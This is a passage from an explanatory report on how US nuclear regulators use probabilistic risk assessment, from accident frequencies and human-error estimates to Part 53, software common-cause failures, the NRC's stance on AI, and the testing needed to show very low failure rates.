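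The NRC had more success using PRA to find weaknesses. In 1988 it asked the owner of every plant to search for vulnerabilities to severe accidents, and nearly all used a PRA. In 1995 it adopted a policy of increasing its use of PRA in all its regulatory work.

### Following one accident through three levels

Analysts divide a full PRA into three levels.

| Level | Question | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
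| 1 | How often does the core suffer damage? | Core damage frequency |
| 2 | How often does radioactive material then escape, how much and how soon? | Frequency of each kind of release |
| 3 | What does the release do to people and land nearby? | Deaths, illness and contamination |

One sequence that often matters is a station blackout, in which a plant loses power from the grid and its own emergency generators fail. A reactor that has shut down still produces heat, and most existing plants need electricity to remove it for long. The numbers here are illustrative:

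- The plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years.
- Both emergency generators fail with a probability of 0.0025.
- Nobody restores power before the core overheats, with a probability of 0.1.

0.03 × 0.0025 × 0.1 = 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year

That is one damaged core in about 133,000 years from this sequence. A real Level 1 model contains thousands of sequences, and the sum of their frequencies is the core damage frequency.

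At Level 2, analysts model what happens to the containment. If it fails early in one in ten blackout accidents, this sequence causes a large early release 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ times a year. At Level 3, they model the weather, the evacuation and the doses people receive. If a person living near the plant has a 1% chance of dying from such a release, the sequence adds 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ to that person's annual risk of death.

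The probabilities in the Level 1 calculation depend on one another. If two generators each fail one time in twenty and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If 5% of their failures have a shared cause, the beta factor model gives about 0.0048, which almost doubles the frequency of the accident sequence.

The cause of the blackout matters as well. Suppose one loss of outside power in ten comes from a severe storm, which raises the chance of losing both generators to 0.01 and the chance of a long outage to 0.5. The storms alone then give:

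0.003 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per year

This is twice the first estimate for all causes. Analysts therefore have to treat storms, earthquakes, floods and fires as separate starting events and work out which safeguards each one would damage.

To address the Lewis group's main complaint, analysts now usually report a range as well as a best estimate. In the NRC's 1990 study of five plants, the average estimate of core damage frequency for Surry, excluding fires and earthquakes, was about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The 90% range was about 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of nearly 20. Station blackout accounted for about two-thirds of the average. Such a range reflects uncertainty in the model's inputs but not the risk from accident sequences that the analysts left out.

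### Putting a probability on human error

Nuclear analysts routinely calculate the probability that operators will make mistakes, using a set of methods called human reliability analysis. They need these probabilities because many accident sequences include an operator action, such as starting a pump or restoring power by hand. The FAA, by contrast, assigns no probability to pilots' mistakes.

One of the simpler methods is SPAR-H, which the NRC published in 2005. Analysts start with a probability of 0.01 for a mistaken diagnosis and 0.001 for a mistake in carrying out an action. They then multiply these by factors for eight influences, including available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures and instrument quality.

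Suppose operators face high stress, which doubles both probabilities, and a moderately complex diagnosis, which doubles the first one again:

- Diagnosis: 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04
- Action: 0.001 × 2 = 0.002
- Total: about 0.042, or one failure in 24 attempts

If the instruments are also misleading, as at Three Mile Island, the method multiplies the diagnosis error by a further 50. The product would be 2, which is impossible for a probability, so SPAR-H has a correction for cases with three or more unfavourable influences. With a combined multiplier of 200:

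(0.01 × 200) / (0.01 × 199 + 1) ≈ 0.67

The operators would then be more likely to fail than to succeed.

Analysts must also decide whether one mistake makes the next more likely. A supervisor who checks an operator's diagnosis sees the same instruments and may share the same misunderstanding. If the supervisor would normally err one time in 100, analysts using an older method called THERP raise that chance to about 6% for low dependence on the operator's error, 15% for moderate dependence and 50% for high dependence. These adjustments can change a result far more than better pump data would.

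The base probabilities and multipliers rest partly on expert judgement. When researchers compared predictions with the performance of real crews at a simulator in Halden, Norway, analyst teams' estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more. The methods also cover operators' omissions better than harmful actions they take because they have misunderstood the situation, as when the operators at Three Mile Island reduced the cooling.

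Even a poor estimate can be better than none. A human reliability analysis of MCAS would have required Boeing to write down a probability that pilots would fail to respond in time and list the conditions it assumed, including the number of simultaneous alerts. A reviewer could then have disputed the figure or asked how high it could go before the design became unacceptable. However, an analyst who shared Boeing's assumptions about the alerts would also have chosen a low probability.

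### The 1986 safety goals

An estimate of total risk is of limited use to a regulator without a standard to compare it with. In August 1986 the NRC issued a policy statement with two general goals. The first is that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of people living nearby. The second is that the risk to society from nuclear plants should be comparable to or lower than that from other ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

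The NRC turned these goals into two quantitative health objectives. The risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person within a mile of the plant, should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other causes. American death rates from around that time give these figures:

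- Accidents: 5 deaths per 10,000 people per year × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁷
- Cancer: 2 deaths per 1,000 people per year × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁶

The share of 0.1% was a policy choice about what counts as insignificant.

Checking the objectives directly requires a Level 3 model with local weather and population. The NRC therefore uses two simpler limits for existing types of reactor: a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year and a large early release frequency of 10⁻⁵. A feasibility study that the NRC published in 2007 shows how they relate to the health objectives. If a large early release gives a person nearby a 3% chance of prompt death, then:

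10⁻⁵ × 0.03 = 3 × 10⁻⁷ per year

This is below 5 × 10⁻⁷. For cancer, the study used a 0.4% chance of death after core damage. Multiplying 10⁻⁴ by 0.004 gives 4 × 10⁻⁷, a fifth of the objective.

A limit of 10⁻⁴ per year for each plant still allows about one damaged core per century in a fleet of 100 reactors. The limit is not directly comparable with the FAA's 10⁻⁹, which is 100,000 times lower, because the NRC's applies to a whole reactor for a year and the FAA's applies to one failure condition for one flight hour. Core damage also does not necessarily kill anyone. Neither the safety goals nor the two working limits are law.

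### Permission to increase the risk slightly

The NRC uses PRA most often to judge proposed changes at licensed plants, such as testing a pump less often or keeping a generator out of service for longer repairs. *Regulatory Guide 1.174*, first issued in 1998 and revised in 2018, describes how a plant's owner can justify such a change by calculating its effect on risk.

| Increase in core damage frequency per year | Increase in large early release frequency per year | How the NRC treats the request |
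|---|---|---|
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Normally does not consider it |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it if the plant's totals are below 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers it without a detailed calculation of the totals, unless they may be much too high |

In the blackout example, suppose longer repairs raise the chance of losing both generators from 0.0025 to 0.0028. The frequency of the sequence then rises from 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 8.4 × 10⁻⁶, an increase of 9 × 10⁻⁷, which is in the lowest band. If the chance rose to 0.004 instead, the increase would be 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the owner would have to show that the whole plant's frequency was below 10⁻⁴.

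A favourable risk estimate is only one of five conditions for a change. The change must also comply with existing regulations unless the owner seeks an exemption, preserve defence in depth, keep sufficient safety margins, and be monitored afterwards. Comparing the risk before and after the change avoids part of the uncertainty, because an error that affects both totals equally disappears when the analyst subtracts one from the other. The comparison does not remove errors about the part of the plant that the owner wants to change.

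### Risk-informed regulation and fixed design rules

The NRC calls this approach "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based" because it does not base decisions on risk estimates alone. The traditional, deterministic rules still apply. Under these rules, engineers choose a set of design-basis accidents, make pessimistic assumptions about each, and show that the plant can withstand it. For a broken cooling pipe in an ordinary water-cooled reactor, they must show, among other things, that the metal around the fuel stays below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). They do not have to estimate how often the pipe will break.

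The rules also include a single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to keep working when any one component fails. Two emergency generators satisfy it because either can supply the power if the other fails. The analysis does not cover the loss of both.

PRAs showed that station blackout, the loss of both offsite power and onsite emergency AC power, was among the larger contributors to risk at many plants. In 1988 the NRC responded with a regulation that requires each plant to withstand a station blackout for a specified time. Owners had to comply even if their own PRA estimated a low risk from blackout.

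Defence in depth means having several different layers of protection. At a typical reactor, they include the metal around the fuel, the steel cooling system, the containment building and an evacuation plan. The layers partly protect against mistakes in the PRA. For example, an owner might propose to leave out the containment building because a PRA estimates the frequency of core damage at 10⁻⁷ per year. If the analyst has overlooked a flood that occurs once in 10,000 years and destroys every safety system, the real frequency is about 10⁻⁴ per year, and nothing is left to stop the release of radioactive material. Engineers who dislike the principle object that nobody has defined how many layers are enough, and that extra equipment can add cost and complexity without much effect on risk.

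### What the law requires of existing plants and under Part 52

Most existing US plants have licences under Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, which dates from 1956. Part 50 has no general requirement for them to maintain a PRA, but every operating plant has one. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the industry's long use of PRA as voluntary.

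A PRA can be a condition for relaxing other requirements. NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) lets owners choose to sort equipment by its importance to safety and relax some special requirements, such as those on testing and documentation, for equipment found to matter little. Before carrying out maintenance, owners must assess and manage the resulting increase in risk, though they need not use a full PRA to do so.

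Part 52, adopted in 1989, lets a company get a standard design approved and obtain a combined licence to build and operate a plant. An applicant for design certification must describe a PRA of the design and its results. The holder of a combined licence must complete a Level 1 and Level 2 PRA before first loading fuel, covering the events and operating conditions for which the NRC has endorsed industry standards. It must then upgrade the PRA every four years. The regulation sets no maximum core damage frequency.

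These duties may change. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported in July on a proposed 553-page rule. In September, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) described the overhaul as covering existing plants as well as new applicants.

### Part 53 and its missing number

Congress told the NRC in 2019 to write rules that would suit any type of reactor. The NRC responded with Part 53, an optional alternative to Parts 50 and 52. The commissioners approved it on 25 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April, according to the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026).

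The law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls PRA "largely complementary" under the older rules but central under Part 53, where it affects equipment classification, emergency planning and security. However, the final text allows alternatives to PRA. eCFR's *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements* requires "a PRA, other SREs, or a combination thereof", and does not prescribe a particular kind of systematic risk evaluation (SRE). The company must update its analysis at least every five years.

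The proposed rule required PRA, but the NRC widened the wording after companies objected. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power, welcomes the change in its analysis *Part 53* because some new designs lack the data and operating history for a full PRA. Anyone applying PRA to AI models faces the same shortage. Instead of a PRA, the designer of a very small reactor might analyse one accident that is worse than any credible one and show that the dose to people outside would be low. This can be convincing if the designer can prove that no credible accident would be worse.

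Part 53 has two main safety criteria. The first covers design-basis accidents, which companies must still analyse deterministically. A person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area must not receive more than 25 rem (250 millisieverts) in any two-hour period after the release begins. The same limit applies at the outer edge of a wider "low-population zone" for the whole time the radioactive cloud takes to pass. According to a footnote in the regulation, 25 rem is a reference value for evaluating designs and not an acceptable emergency dose for the public. One commenter pointed out that international recommendations for accidents range from 2 to 10 rem, but the NRC kept 25 rem for consistency with its other rules.

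The second criterion covers all other accident sequences that the plant's safety case must include. Under eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, the company must use "comprehensive risk metrics" and meet objectives "acceptable to" the NRC. The regulation gives no number for either.

NRC staff wanted to make the 1986 health objectives one of several performance standards in the rule, but the commissioners had them removed. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Final Rule* (2026) explains that leaving out specific metrics would cut costs while maintaining safety. In its March 2026 replies to public comments, the NRC says that companies may use the health objectives, use the limits on core damage and large early release, or propose something else. It notes that "core damage" may have no useful meaning for some designs. In a molten salt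 reactor, for example, the fuel can be liquid in normal operation.

The Union of Concerned Scientists told the NRC that the requirement was subjective and would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones. Another commenter asked for a specific number. A third considered it unrealistic to expect a company to invent and defend a new measure of risk within a single application, when the NRC had needed years to develop its own. The NRC replied that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough", and that companies can avoid developing a new measure by using the established objectives. The Breakthrough Institute expects most of them to do so. The 1986 figures would then become an unwritten standard, and a company that chose something else would have to defend it.

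The Licensing Modernization Project, an industry effort whose method the NRC has endorsed, gives some idea of how a company might comply. The method sorts accident sequences by frequency. Those expected more than once in 100 years count as anticipated events, those down to once in 10,000 years as design-basis events, and those down to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year as beyond-design-basis events. The blackout sequence above, at 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, belongs in the last group. The method allows higher doses for less frequent sequences, and analysts also compare the combined risk of all sequences with the health objectives.

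Part 53 also drops the single-failure criterion. NRC's *Part 53* page argues that the criterion ignores how much a component matters to overall risk, and that risk analysis, defence in depth and monitoring can replace it. The FAA, by contrast, had restored its written ban on catastrophic single failures less than two years earlier. An airliner has no equivalent of a containment building or an evacuation plan, which may justify some of the difference. Part 53 still bars a company from relying on a single engineered feature, human action or programme, "no matter how robust", for sequences other than design-basis accidents. Morgan Lewis notes that inherent characteristics of the design can count as an additional protection. The Breakthrough Institute objects that the restriction can add layers that barely reduce the risk.

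| Rules | Is a risk assessment compulsory? | Limit on overall accident risk in the regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Part 50, existing plants | No general duty to have a PRA | None |
| Part 52 | Yes, a PRA | None |
| Part 53 | Yes, a PRA or another systematic evaluation | None, but the NRC must accept the company's objectives |

Much of the guidance is unfinished. In August 2026 the NRC published a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), on how to set the missing numbers. The same month it reissued Regulatory Guide 1.247, on whether a PRA for a reactor not cooled by ordinary water is good enough to rely on. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026) describes that guide, whose first trial period began in 2022, as still on trial,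 with technical issues that the staff hope to resolve by testing it on real applications. PRAs for new plants also need a failure probability for digital controls, which engineers struggle to estimate for software.

### Predicted and observed core damage

One advantage of nuclear power as a test of these methods is that its few accidents are well documented. Five large power reactors have suffered core melts: Three Mile Island Unit 2 in 1979, Chernobyl Unit 4 in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi Units 1, 2 and 3 in 2011. The world's power reactors have accumulated about 20,000 reactor-years of operation, so the rate is one core melt per 4,000 reactor-years, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. This is five times the estimate in the Reactor Safety Study.

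Treating Fukushima as one accident leaves three, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per year. If accidents occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing at least three depends on the true frequency as follows:

| Assumed frequency per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 32% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 8% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The record is therefore compatible with the NRC's limit of 10⁻⁴, fits poorly with the Reactor Safety Study's figure, and is very hard to reconcile with a worldwide average of 10⁻⁵. Counting partial melts at early reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would make the comparison worse.

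Fukushima also showed how a PRA can go wrong. The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the plant's outside power. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site and disabled 12 of its 13 emergency generators. The owner, TEPCO, had designed the defences for a wave of less than six metres, and risk assessments of the plant had concentrated on failures inside it. The probability of two generators failing together is 0.0025 in the blackout example, but it was close to 1 for generators in the path of that wave. If such a tsunami comes once in 1,000 years, it contributes a frequency of nearly 10⁻³ per year, more than 100 times that of the whole blackout sequence.

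The physicist M. V. Ramana argued soon after the accident that the history of severe accidents contradicted the industry's low estimates of their likelihood, and that analysts cannot foresee every way a complex plant might fail. Romney Duffey, commenting on Part 53, similarly told the NRC that frequencies too low to fall within human experience cannot be verified.

Defenders of PRA reply that Chernobyl had an unusual design with no Western-style containment, and that nobody had approved it on the basis of a modern PRA. They add that the accidents led to better equipment and training, so an average over six decades may overstate today's risk. US reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt. Defenders also argue that a competent analysis of Fukushima would have included tsunamis. Geologists had found deposits from a very large tsunami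 that struck in 869, and in 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible.

The reply about design is fair, since an assessment of Surry does not apply to Chernobyl. The American record is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if the true frequency were 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, there would be about a 37% chance of no accident in 4,000 reactor-years. The defence of PRA after Fukushima, that the method could have handled the tsunami, also concedes that the published risk figures did not include it. A regulator who relied on those figures could not have detected the omission from the total.

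After Fukushima, the NRC ordered plant owners in March 2012 to re-examine their earthquake and flood hazards and to obtain portable pumps and generators that crews could use if a plant lost all normal power for any reason. It did not ask for a lower calculated accident frequency. A regulation made the portable equipment a permanent requirement in 2019. If crews could connect the equipment in time in two out of three blackouts, it would cut the frequency of the example sequence from 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year. It would also help in accidents that the model left out.

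## Software in reactor protection systems

A reactor protection system compares readings such as power, temperature and pressure with fixed limits, and shuts the reactor down if one is crossed. A related system starts the emergency cooling. American plants originally ran both systems on analog electronics, without software. As that equipment became hard to replace, owners turned to computers, and the NRC had to decide how much protection several copies of one program provide.

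### Why four channels may count as one

Suppose a protection system has four channels and shuts the reactor down when any two of them detect a problem. It fails only if at least three channels fail. If each channel fails independently once in 1,000 demands, the probability of that is:

4 × (10⁻³)³ = 4 × 10⁻⁹ per demand

If all four channels run the same program, and one demand in 100,000 produces readings that the program mishandles, the system fails about once in 100,000 demands. That is 2,500 times the earlier rate.

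The NRC warns in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), its guidance for staff who review digital controls, that a software error can go undetected through design reviews and testing until an unusual plant condition triggers it. Digital systems also tend to combine functions that used to have separate equipment, so one error can affect several safeguards.

Protection software can also act when it should not, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. The NRC tells reviewers that this may be worse than doing nothing. If the software starts only part of the emergency cooling but reports that all of it is running, operators may need longer to understand the problem than if nothing had started.

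### The 1993 policy

Regulators worried about common-cause failures in protection systems before those systems contained software. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission told designers to consider "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements". Twenty years later, NRC staff proposed that digital plants should have some diversity, such as a reliable analog backup. Diversity here means doing the same job in two ways, with different equipment, software or physical principles, so that one mistake is unlikely to defeat both.

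Critics accepted the concern but objected to the remedy. A letter in the NRC's files argued that the staff had confused the choice between digital and analog with separate questions about wiring and software. It compared a general demand for diversity to requiring an aircraft to carry both turbine and piston engines.

The commissioners settled on a compromise in July 1993. The NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* contains four points, which amount to this procedure:

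1. Look for ways in which a common failure could defeat the digital system.
2. Assume that each such failure happens during each accident in the plant's safety analysis, and calculate how the plant would respond.
3. If the failure could disable a safety function, provide a different means of doing the same job or another job that protects the plant.
4. Give operators separate displays and controls in the main control room for the most important safety functions.

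The commissioners made the policy easier to meet. They classed common-cause software failures as beyond the design basis, so applicants may use realistic assumptions instead of the usual pessimistic ones. The backup need not meet the strict standards for safety equipment if it is good enough for the job. An operator can also serve as the backup, given enough time and working instruments. The commissioners treated the staff's demand for hardwired controls as general guidance only.

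Under this procedure, applicants assume that the software has failed and show that the plant can withstand the failure. They do not have to estimate how often the software will fail. Under the current review guidance, the radiation released while the software has failed must stay within the normal dose limits in a serious accident and within a tenth of those limits in more common events.

The 1993 decision is Commission policy, and *Branch Technical Position 7-19* is staff guidance, so neither is a regulation, but some binding rules support them. One of the NRC's general design criteria requires designers to use diversity "to the extent practical" to prevent the loss of protection. The NRC has also written standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers into its regulations, making those standards compulsory for the plants they cover.

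### Oconee's digital upgrade

Duke Energy's Oconee plant in South Carolina was the first in the United States to replace both its shutdown system and its emergency cooling controls with an integrated digital system, according to the NRC (2010). Its three reactors had used analog protection equipment from the 1970s. Duke chose Teleperm XS, a computer system from the French company Areva. Any two of the shutdown system's four channels can stop the reactor, and the system that starts emergency cooling acts when two of its three channels agree.

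Duke first had to show that the plant could survive a common-cause software failure. *Defense in Depth and Diversity Assessment* (Jones, 2003) set out the company's analysis for the NRC. Duke argued that the shutdown software and the cooling software were different enough that they were unlikely to fail together, but it assumed in the analysis that both failed. It then examined 16 events, including a stuck coolant pump, a broken steam pipe and a loss of outside power.

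The plant met Duke's criteria in 15 of the 16. In many, an existing backup shutdown system stopped the reactor without using the new software. In others, operators had time to act. The exception was a break in one of the largest cooling pipes, where the loss of automatic low-pressure injection delayed emergency cooling water for too long.

Duke asked the NRC to excuse it from adding a separate automatic signal for that injection. It argued that operators would detect a small leak and act before the pipe broke completely, a justification the NRC had accepted elsewhere. Duke also considered it very unlikely that a large break and a software failure would happen at the same time. Teleperm's processor modules had run for more than 15 million hours in plant operation without a reported software failure.

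Most of the hours in that record probably covered ordinary conditions, so they are weak evidence that the software would respond correctly to the readings from a large pipe break. Multiplying the chance of a break by the chance of a software failure also assumes that the two are independent, but the break itself would produce the unusual readings that could expose a software error.

The system Duke installed included separate backup signals for low-pressure and high-pressure injection, according to Nuclear News' *Duke Upgrades to Digital I&C at Oconee* (2011). The first reactor received it in spring 2011 and the others followed in 2012 and 2013. Nuclear News put the cost of the Teleperm system at $250 million.

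The review was slow. Duke withdrew its first application, filed in 2006, because Areva was still designing the plant-specific software and hardware. Review of the second ran from January 2008 to January 2010 and involved 142 document submissions and four NRC audits, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The magazine blamed the delay mainly on Duke and Areva, which had departed from established guidance without giving the NRC enough information to judge their alternatives. It also quoted the NRC as saying that quality assurance alone had not been effective enough at preventing common-cause failures, even in high-integrity digital systems.

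Simulator training and tests showed that the backups could change how operators should run the protection systems. The NRC also learned after its safety evaluation that the designers had not fully considered how to test the equipment during operation while keeping the reactor protected.

Other regulators have been at least as cautious. Finland required an automatic hardwired backup at its Olkiluoto 3 reactor, and Britain required a hardwired backup at Sizewell B.

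### The 2023 decision to allow risk arguments

The 1993 policy required a diverse backup whenever a common failure could disable a safety function, even if the plant would seldom need that function. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) proposed on behalf of the NRC staff that applicants also be allowed to use risk estimates. The commissioners approved the proposal with some changes on 25 May 2023. An applicant can now avoid adding a backup by showing that the failure "is not risk significant" (NRC, *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*).

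In the simplest version of this argument, the applicant sets the probability of the software failure to 1 in the plant's PRA and calculates how much the risk rises. The failure counts as not risk significant if it adds less than 10⁻⁶ per year to the core damage frequency and less than 10⁻⁷ to the frequency of a large early release. These are the same thresholds that the NRC uses for the smallest changes at existing plants. The figures in this example are invented:

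| Function the software controls | Times needed per year | Chance that the remaining safeguards fail | Added core damage frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling after a rare pipe break | 10⁻⁴ | 0.005 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Reactor shutdown | 1 | 0.005 | 5 × 10⁻³ |

The cooling function passes the core damage test, but the shutdown function misses it by a factor of 5,000 because the plant uses it so often. This kind of risk argument therefore helps mainly with functions that the plant rarely uses or that already have strong backups.

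An applicant may instead use a probability below 1 if it can justify the figure as conservative. For the shutdown function to pass, the software would have to fail on fewer than 1 in 5,000 demands. But Dorman told the commissioners that there was too little experience to give confidence in any probability for these failures, and that the staff could not approve quantitative arguments that better design had made a failure less likely in the most important systems.

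As with other risk-informed changes, the applicant must still preserve safety margins and defence in depth. If the failure passes all these tests, the NRC accepts normal design and verification as enough protection against it. If not, the applicant must justify other preventive measures or provide a diverse backup.

The commissioners went further than their staff on the fourth point of the policy. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, wanted to use risk arguments for the separate controls in the control room as well. The staff considered this impractical because operators without those controls could not take over if the software failed. The commissioners kept the requirement but let applicants propose another approach if the plant design is equally safe.

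### Ruling out a software failure

Applicants can skip analyzing the consequences of a common failure if they can show that the failure need not be considered. The NRC's review guidance describes several ways to show this.

An applicant can build diversity into the digital system, so that each of two different parts can carry out the safety function alone. The parts must not share power supplies, memory or communications whose failure would disable both. The NRC applies the same restriction to engineering and maintenance tools, because a faulty tool could introduce the same error into both parts.

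Testing is acceptable only if it is exhaustive, meaning that it covers every combination of inputs, every possible sequence of them and every path through the program. The sequences make this impractical even for a small device. With 20 on/off inputs there are about a million combinations, and about 1.1 trillion ways for one combination to follow another. At 1,000 tests per second, testing those pairs alone would take about 35 years.

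The NRC will also consider other measures, such as a watchdog timer that does not depend on the main software and puts equipment into a safe state if that software stops. For less important equipment, such as a control room chiller, the applicant can rely on a qualitative argument about the design, the development process and operating experience.

### Putting software into a risk assessment

A PRA that leaves out software implicitly gives it a failure probability of zero. In 1997 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that the NRC include software failures in PRAs of digital plants. The NRC has since funded a long research programme, much of it at Brookhaven National Laboratory.

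Researchers first had to settle a dispute over whether it makes sense to assign a probability to software failure. Experts at a 2009 Brookhaven workshop concluded that it does, because nobody can predict when conditions in the plant will trigger an error remaining in the software.

Brookhaven then reviewed ways to estimate the probability. **Software reliability growth models** predict how many errors remain from the falling rate at which testers find them. They need a history of failures, which well-made protection software may not provide. **Bayesian belief networks** convert experts' ratings of how well developers did each stage of the work into a likely number of remaining errors, and then into a failure probability. They can use the evidence that development assurance produces, but the result depends heavily on the experts' judgement about how quality relates to errors.

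The third main approach, **statistical testing**, estimates the probability from the software's performance on a random sample of realistic demands. Brookhaven and Idaho National Laboratory tried it on a control system at the Advanced Test Reactor, a research reactor. The system controls a loop of pressurised water used for experiments, and can signal the reactor to shut down if conditions in the loop become unsafe.

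The researchers chose the tests by sampling accident sequences from a PRA, so more likely sequences appeared more often. They simulated each sequence to calculate how pressure, temperature and flow would change, then fed those readings into a test version of the control system and checked whether it called for a shutdown. Automating these steps let them test thousands of different demands.

If the software handles 10,000 demands in such a study without a failure, an analyst can say with 95% confidence that its probability of failure is below about 3 in 10,000. This would not quite be enough for the shutdown function in the earlier example, which needed 2 in 10,000. The estimate also applies only to the mixture of accidents in the PRA, so the tests would omit any sequence that the analysts overlooked. If the simulation calculates the readings wrongly, the tests will also use the wrong demands.

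Operating experience is not yet enough to estimate software failure rates the way analysts do for pumps, because incident reports from US plants often lack the hours of use, number of demands or precise cause. Zhang, Bao and colleagues, in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, still describe common-cause software failures as an obstacle to approving digital technology, and note that most existing analyses concentrate on hardware.

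### What the NRC has said about AI

The NRC's main public document on AI is NUREG-2261, its strategic plan for 2023–2027. It is a plan for the agency's own preparation, including staff training and research, and places no duties on plant owners. The NRC distinguishes four levels of AI use, according to how much the machine decides:

- **Insight:** the machine assists a person who makes the decision.
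- **Collaboration:** the machine takes a larger part, but a person still decides.
- **Operation:** the machine decides under human supervision.
- **Full autonomy:** the machine decides without human intervention.

The NRC expects regulatory scrutiny to increase with an AI system's autonomy. But autonomy alone is a poor measure of danger, because a neural network that only advises operators could still mislead them during an accident.

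In September 2024 the NRC and the Canadian and British nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI. The three agencies advise developers to consider both the consequences of an AI failure and the system's autonomy. They also recommend applying established engineering principles and managing the AI throughout its life, including after installation. The paper sets out shared principles and has no legal force.

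The NRC also commissioned the Southwest Research Institute to look for gaps in its regulatory guides. The institute's 2024 review found possible gaps in the guidance on testing and on software for critical uses, and it identified guides that assume a person will carry out an action. An owner who wanted to automate such an action with AI would have little guidance on what evidence to provide.

No US nuclear plant is publicly known to use a learned component for a safety function. Plant owners have started by using AI for office work. In November 2024, for example, Pacific Gas and Electric announced an AI tool to help staff at its Diablo Canyon plant in California search technical documents. The tool does not control the reactor, but a wrong answer could still matter if an engineer relied on it.

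An owner who proposed a neural network for reactor protection could follow the 1993 approach without knowing the network's failure rate. The owner would assume that the copies in all four channels fail together and show that a different system protects the reactor. The owner would also have to show that the plant could withstand the network's wrong actions, which are harder to list in advance than those of a program that compares readings with fixed limits.

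## How much testing a very low failure rate needs

Cars and airliners, unlike reactors, do not always have another system that can take over when a component fails. When they don't, the maker has to show that failures are rare enough. The most direct evidence is a long test without a failure.

### The formula for failure-free testing

Suppose failures occur independently of one another at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is:

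P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT)

If a program runs for T hours without failing, a high value of λ becomes hard to believe, because it would have made such a clean test unlikely. To be 95% confident, engineers rule out every rate at which the chance of a clean test would be below 5%. For a general confidence level of 1 − a, they set e^(−λT) equal to a and solve for the highest rate they cannot rule out:

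λ = −ln(a) / T

At 95% confidence, a is 0.05 and −ln(a) is about 3.0, so the limit is simply 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours. A thousand hours supports a claim of about 3 × 10⁻³ per hour. For the FAA's 10⁻⁹, which came from accident rates in the 1960s, the test would have to last:

T = 3.0 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years

A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years to complete the test. Accepting only 50% confidence would still require 690 million hours. If the program failed once during the test, the requirement at 95% confidence would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. If the developers then corrected the fault, they would have a new program and, strictly speaking, would have to start counting again.

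### Two papers from 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a flight control system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. That probability means an average of ten billion hours between failures. With one copy on test, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, and they noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

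They also examined reliability growth models, which Brookhaven later reviewed for reactor software. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd error alone would take 340,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by treating probability as a degree of belief. On their analysis, an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failure should put the chance of another s failure-free hours at t / (t + s). The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours to give even odds of a billion more.

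Debugging slows down because testers tend to find the errors that occur often, and the rare ones remain. In data from some large systems, about a third of the errors each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A good development record is not enough either. If a company's method has succeeded on all ten of its previous products, an observer with no other information should give it an 11/12 chance of succeeding next time, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. "Success" here means that each of the ten products really was ultra-reliable, which the company could hardly have verified.

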